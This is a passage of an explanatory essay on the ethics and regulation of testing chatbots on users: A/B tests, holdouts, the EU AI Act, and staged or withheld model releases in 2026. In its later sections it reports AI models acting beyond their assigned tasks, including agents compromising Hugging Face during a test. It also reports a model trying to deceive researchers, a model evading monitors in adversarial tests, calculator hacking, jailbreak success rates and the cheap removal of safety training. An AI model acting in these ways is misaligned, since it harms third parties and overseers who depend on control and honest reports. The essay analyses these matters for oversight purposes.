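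Other persuasion studies suggest that consent was more feasible than the Zurich team claimed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all participants gave informed consent, but the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) exposed people to false claims after warning them that some information might be inaccurate, and corrected the claims before they left. Such studies are somewhat less realistic, because paid volunteers aren't defending opinions they chose to post. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, which involved no unwitting subjects but couldn't show whether any poster would have changed their mind.

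### The case for experimenting

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, argues in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) that people wrongly see an A/B test as riskier than imposing A or B on everyone. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, with unknown effects on their moods, and few users objected until it measured those effects.

For a chatbot, an experiment can injure fewer users than a full launch. Suppose the old version seriously injures one user in a million each week and the new one injures two. Giving the new version to 10% of 1.2 billion users for a week would cause about 120 extra injuries. With a control group of the same size, the developer would see about 240 cases against 120, a gap of more than six standard errors if it hears of every case. Launching to everyone would cause 1,200 extra injuries that week, and the developer would have no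 control group to show that the new version caused them.

This argument assumes that the developer would otherwise have launched to everyone, but it could also have replayed old conversations, which exposes nobody, or started with volunteers. The argument is even weaker for the two scandals. Facebook was not about to launch a gloomier News Feed, and no one planned to release AI accounts posing as trauma counselors on r/ChangeMyView as a product, so the experiments themselves created the exposure. An A/B test of a version that the developer does intend to release mostly delays that version for some people.

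### What people object to

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested public attitudes in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which covered 16 studies and 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a catheter. Some participants read that the director printed the steps on the back of doctors' badges, some that the director put them on posters, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to either method to see which worked better. People tended to accept either policy for everyone but object to the test. The pattern appeared across nine topics, including self-driving car design, and even when people had no reason to prefer one policy.

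Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) came to a different conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies of corporate policies, people who accepted every policy in an experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes or no consent. People who found one of the policies unacceptable disliked the experiment too, but less than they disliked that policy.

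The same three researchers showed how averages could create the false appearance of aversion to experiments. Suppose half the participants rate policy A 5 out of 5 and policy B 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If people rate an experiment as low as the policy they like less, everyone gives it a 2. The experiment's average is then well below that of either policy, although nobody rates it lower than both policies.

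Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) checked this by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 participants, people often disapproved of the experiment although they approved of both policies. So some people object to the experiment itself, and the averages in the 2019 paper were not only an artifact. The frequency of that objection varies by scenario, and all these studies predate ChatGPT.

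Both camps' results support the minimum rule that a developer shouldn't run an A/B test unless it would be willing to give either version to everyone. Microsoft's test that deliberately worsened Bing's search results, described earlier, fails this rule. Meeting the rule doesn't establish consent, because a user may object to a test that most people would accept.

### Equipoise, stopping rules and review

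Medical researchers justify random assignment by equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Benjamin Freedman argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that the uncertainty that matters is the expert community's, not the individual doctor's. Doctors nearly always have a hunch, so few trials could start if a hunch ruled them out. Similarly, an engineer's belief that a new model is safer doesn't make it wrong to test that model against the old one while informed colleagues disagree or the evidence is thin.

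Equipoise can exist for one group of users and not another. A new model may write better code but do worse with teenagers in distress. If the developer already has good evidence that the model does worse with these teenagers, being uncertain about the overall average doesn't justify randomly assigning them to it.

A holdout group is likely to start with equipoise and lose it. Take the earlier example of 6 million people kept on an old version that seriously harms one user in a million each week, while the other 1.194 billion have moved to a new one. If the new version halves the rate, the holdout group suffers three extra cases a week, or 78 over a planned 26 weeks. Under the sequential test for incident counts described earlier, the holdout would typically stop after seven or eight weeks. By then the group would have had about 45 cases, compared with about 22 if it had been on the new version.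 Stopping then instead of at 26 weeks would spare about 55 people.

The developer should write this rule before the holdout begins, because a team that wants six months of data will find reasons to wait once the results arrive. The rule should also cover precursors of harm. If blinded graders find that the old model encourages delusions three times as often as the new one, waiting for injuries would use people to confirm a risk already found in the logs. The developer could then move the whole holdout group to the new version, or only the people at risk. The second option keeps the comparison going for everyone else, but the experiment can no longer measure the harm that mattered most.

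A company can fairly argue that it isn't a doctor, and that the holdout group is no worse off than everyone was before the launch, as long as the old version is merely less good. That argument is much weaker once the company knows the old version is dangerous and can fix the problem with a software switch.

In many drug trials, a committee independent of the sponsor sees the results for each group while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. A chatbot developer could give the same role to people outside the product team whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, but they would need the power to stop the test. The University of Zurich's ethics committee could only give advice on the Reddit persuasion experiment, and Cornell's review board decided that it didn't need to review Facebook's emotional contagion study. In 2025, OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o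 update, but the company gave more weight to its A/B results.

### What the law requires

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on human-subject research, applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. It generally doesn't cover a company that tests its own product with its own money. It also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a test meant only to choose between two models might not count, even at a university. The Food and Drug Administration has its own consent rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, but they would apply to a chatbot only if it were regulated as a device. Maryland extends the federal standards to all human-subject research in the state, however it is funded. Consumer law can punish a company for misleading its users, but it deals more with a company's promises than with its experiments.

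The Common Rule lets a review board waive consent if the study poses minimal risk and couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and if the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights. Where appropriate, researchers must tell participants afterwards. A short comparison of two well-tested chatbots might qualify, but a test of a version suspected of encouraging self-harm would not.

The EU's AI Act is stricter but covers few chatbot tests. Article 60 lets providers run real-world tests, before market release, of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, such as tools for hiring, grading students or judging creditworthiness. The provider must submit a test plan to a national authority for approval, which it can generally assume if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last six months and can be extended once for six more. The provider must protect people made vulnerable by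 age or disability, have qualified staff oversee the test, be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs, and report serious incidents.

Article 61 requires consent before the test begins. The provider must explain its purpose, duration and possible inconvenience, and participants can refuse or withdraw without penalty or explanation. They can also ask for an output to be reversed. The provider must record the consent and give participants a copy.

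Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments agreed that year postpone the main duties on Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, but they don't postpone these articles, which are in a different chapter of the Act. Neither article covers an ordinary A/B test between two versions of a general chatbot already on sale. Under these articles, a company therefore needs specific consent to try an unreleased hiring tool on 500 applicants but not to try a warmer chatbot personality on 50 million lonely users. EU data protection law still governs how it uses their conversations.

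### Harms that a small release doesn't limit

The argument for a canary release assumes that exposing 1% of users to a model causes about 1% of the harm that a full release would. This is true of harms that affect users independently, such as bad medical advice, but not of several of the worst dangers.

Releasing a model to only a few users may do little to prevent a misuse that could cause mass harm by succeeding once. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for a major cyberattack and each has a 5% chance of succeeding. Releasing it to everyone makes at least one successful attack almost certain. A random 1% of users would include about ten of these people, and the chance of a successful attack would still be about 40%, so cutting exposure a hundredfold would cut the risk by a factor of only 2.5. If each attacker had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same limit would cut the overall risk from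 about 10% to 0.1%. A small release therefore reduces risk by a much larger factor when a model is nearly harmless than when it is dangerous.

The attackers wouldn't be a random 1% of users either, because someone who opens 300 accounts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one into the canary. Persistence also helps attackers get past safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks, or tricks, to get forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. This overstates the danger of the whole system, because OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers that look for abuse.

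**Harm to third parties.** The victims of a scam or a hospital hack may never have used the chatbot, so they can't consent to the experiment, and the chatbot's logs don't record their injuries. An A/B test can also miss harm that falls equally on both groups. If people in the treatment group use the new version to write better phishing emails, the emails will reach both groups, and each will lose about the same amount of money.

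A model can harm third parties before it has any public users. In 2026, OpenAI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated also played a key role, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. A staged release could not have limited the incident, because it happened during development.

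Rolling back a model doesn't recover the files it deleted or the money it sent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and stops actions that look unauthorized, but that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors in adversarial tests where it was told to. A developer could also expand an agent's permissions in stages before releasing it to more users, first letting it read files, then draft changes, then make changes that a person has approved. Each stage would show what the agent tries to do while people can still prevent it.

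A developer can't recall model weights that people have downloaded, and a single copy is enough to spread them. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly. Users can also remove a model's safety training. *BadLlama* (2023) describes doing this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Useful comparisons therefore have to be made before any weights are released, because even a limited release may soon become public.

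### Limited and withheld releases in 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google limited access to three models by choosing their users or by having none.

| Model | First users | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Selected organizations, from September 3 | Paying ChatGPT users and developers; fewer people got the strongest hacking abilities |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Vetted cyber defenders, from September 30 | General release on October 13 |
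| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | No public users | OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI first slowed the release in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI then concluded that Astra did have them, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the first users were organizations in a program called Daybreak Access, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

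Google first gave Argon to a very limited group focused on cyber defense and planned to widen access once it was convinced the model was robust (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described this as withholding the model from the public for now. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

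OpenAI went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Cancelling the launch kept the model from harming users, but it also means nobody will learn how much harm it would have done. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

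### What chosen users can teach

Limited access to a model is a good way to show that it can do a particular thing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that, according to Google, Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. One such case is enough to establish the ability without a control group. Likewise, if one tester's agent deletes a database, that shows the agent can do so.

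Early access for selected users is a poor way to estimate how often something will happen to other people. Argon's early users got access through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which is for "high-priority defenders" such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google picked them because they were unlikely to misuse the model, so a lack of misuse among them is almost no evidence about how the public would behave. Even in a random sample, finding no incidents among 300 organizations would rule out only rates above about 1%.

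The chosen users may also have a different version of the model from the public's. Argon's vetted defenders got the model without guardrails, the protections that refuse or block dangerous requests. Their experience shows what the model can do for skilled people who face no refusals, but the safety of the public release depends on how well the guardrails work.

A developer could get a fairer comparison by drawing lots when more organizations qualify than it can admit. If 400 qualify for 200 places, it could compare the 200 winners with the 200 still waiting, for example by counting the flaws each group fixes in a month. The result would apply to organizations that want early access and pass the checks. But the program exists to give defenders a head start on attackers, and a lottery might leave a hospital waiting while a less important applicant goes first. Thirteen days is also too short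 to learn much from either group.

### Iterative deployment and its critics

OpenAI argues that releasing models step by step, which it calls iterative deployment, is a safety measure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" and said that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt and write rules. The company says it can't predict in the laboratory every way people will use or abuse a model. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it said it now expects advanced AI to arrive through a series of increasingly useful systems, each offering lessons for the next, rather than in a single leap. It attributes its caution over GPT-2 to the older view.

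Good evidence supports part of this argument. OpenAI's graders and replays missed or misjudged several behaviors, such as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, that the company could measure only in real use. But the argument supports releasing models to some users and doesn't explain why they should then go to everyone. For example, OpenAI could have learned the lesson of the April 2025 GPT-4o update by grading conversations from the small A/B test it had already run.

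Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected in 2025 that OpenAI was rewriting its history, since releasing GPT-2 in stages and sharing the lessons was iterative deployment. Brundage worried that, under the new account, the company would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it held anything back. The disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. If a model can cause only small, reversible harms, it is reasonable to release it and correct mistakes. If its first serious failure could be a mass attack, correcting mistakes after release would be too late, and the developer should have to show that the model is safe enough before anyone gets access to it.

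Other critics doubt that companies should make that judgment alone. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that tests can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable rules led by governments.

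The pace of releases is also a problem for OpenAI's own argument. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. If a harm took three months to appear, two or three newer models would already be out, and the feedback would be about a version that most people no longer used.
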